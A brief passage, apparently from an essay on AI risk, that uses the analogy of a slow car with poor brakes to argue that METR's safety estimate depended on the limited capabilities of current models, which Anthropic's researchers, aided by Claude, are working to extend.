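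A car that can't exceed 10 kilometres an hour may be safe enough with poor brakes, but that doesn't show it would be safe with a larger engine. METR's estimate similarly depended on the models' limited abilities, and Anthropic's researchers, with Claude's help, are working to remove those limits.
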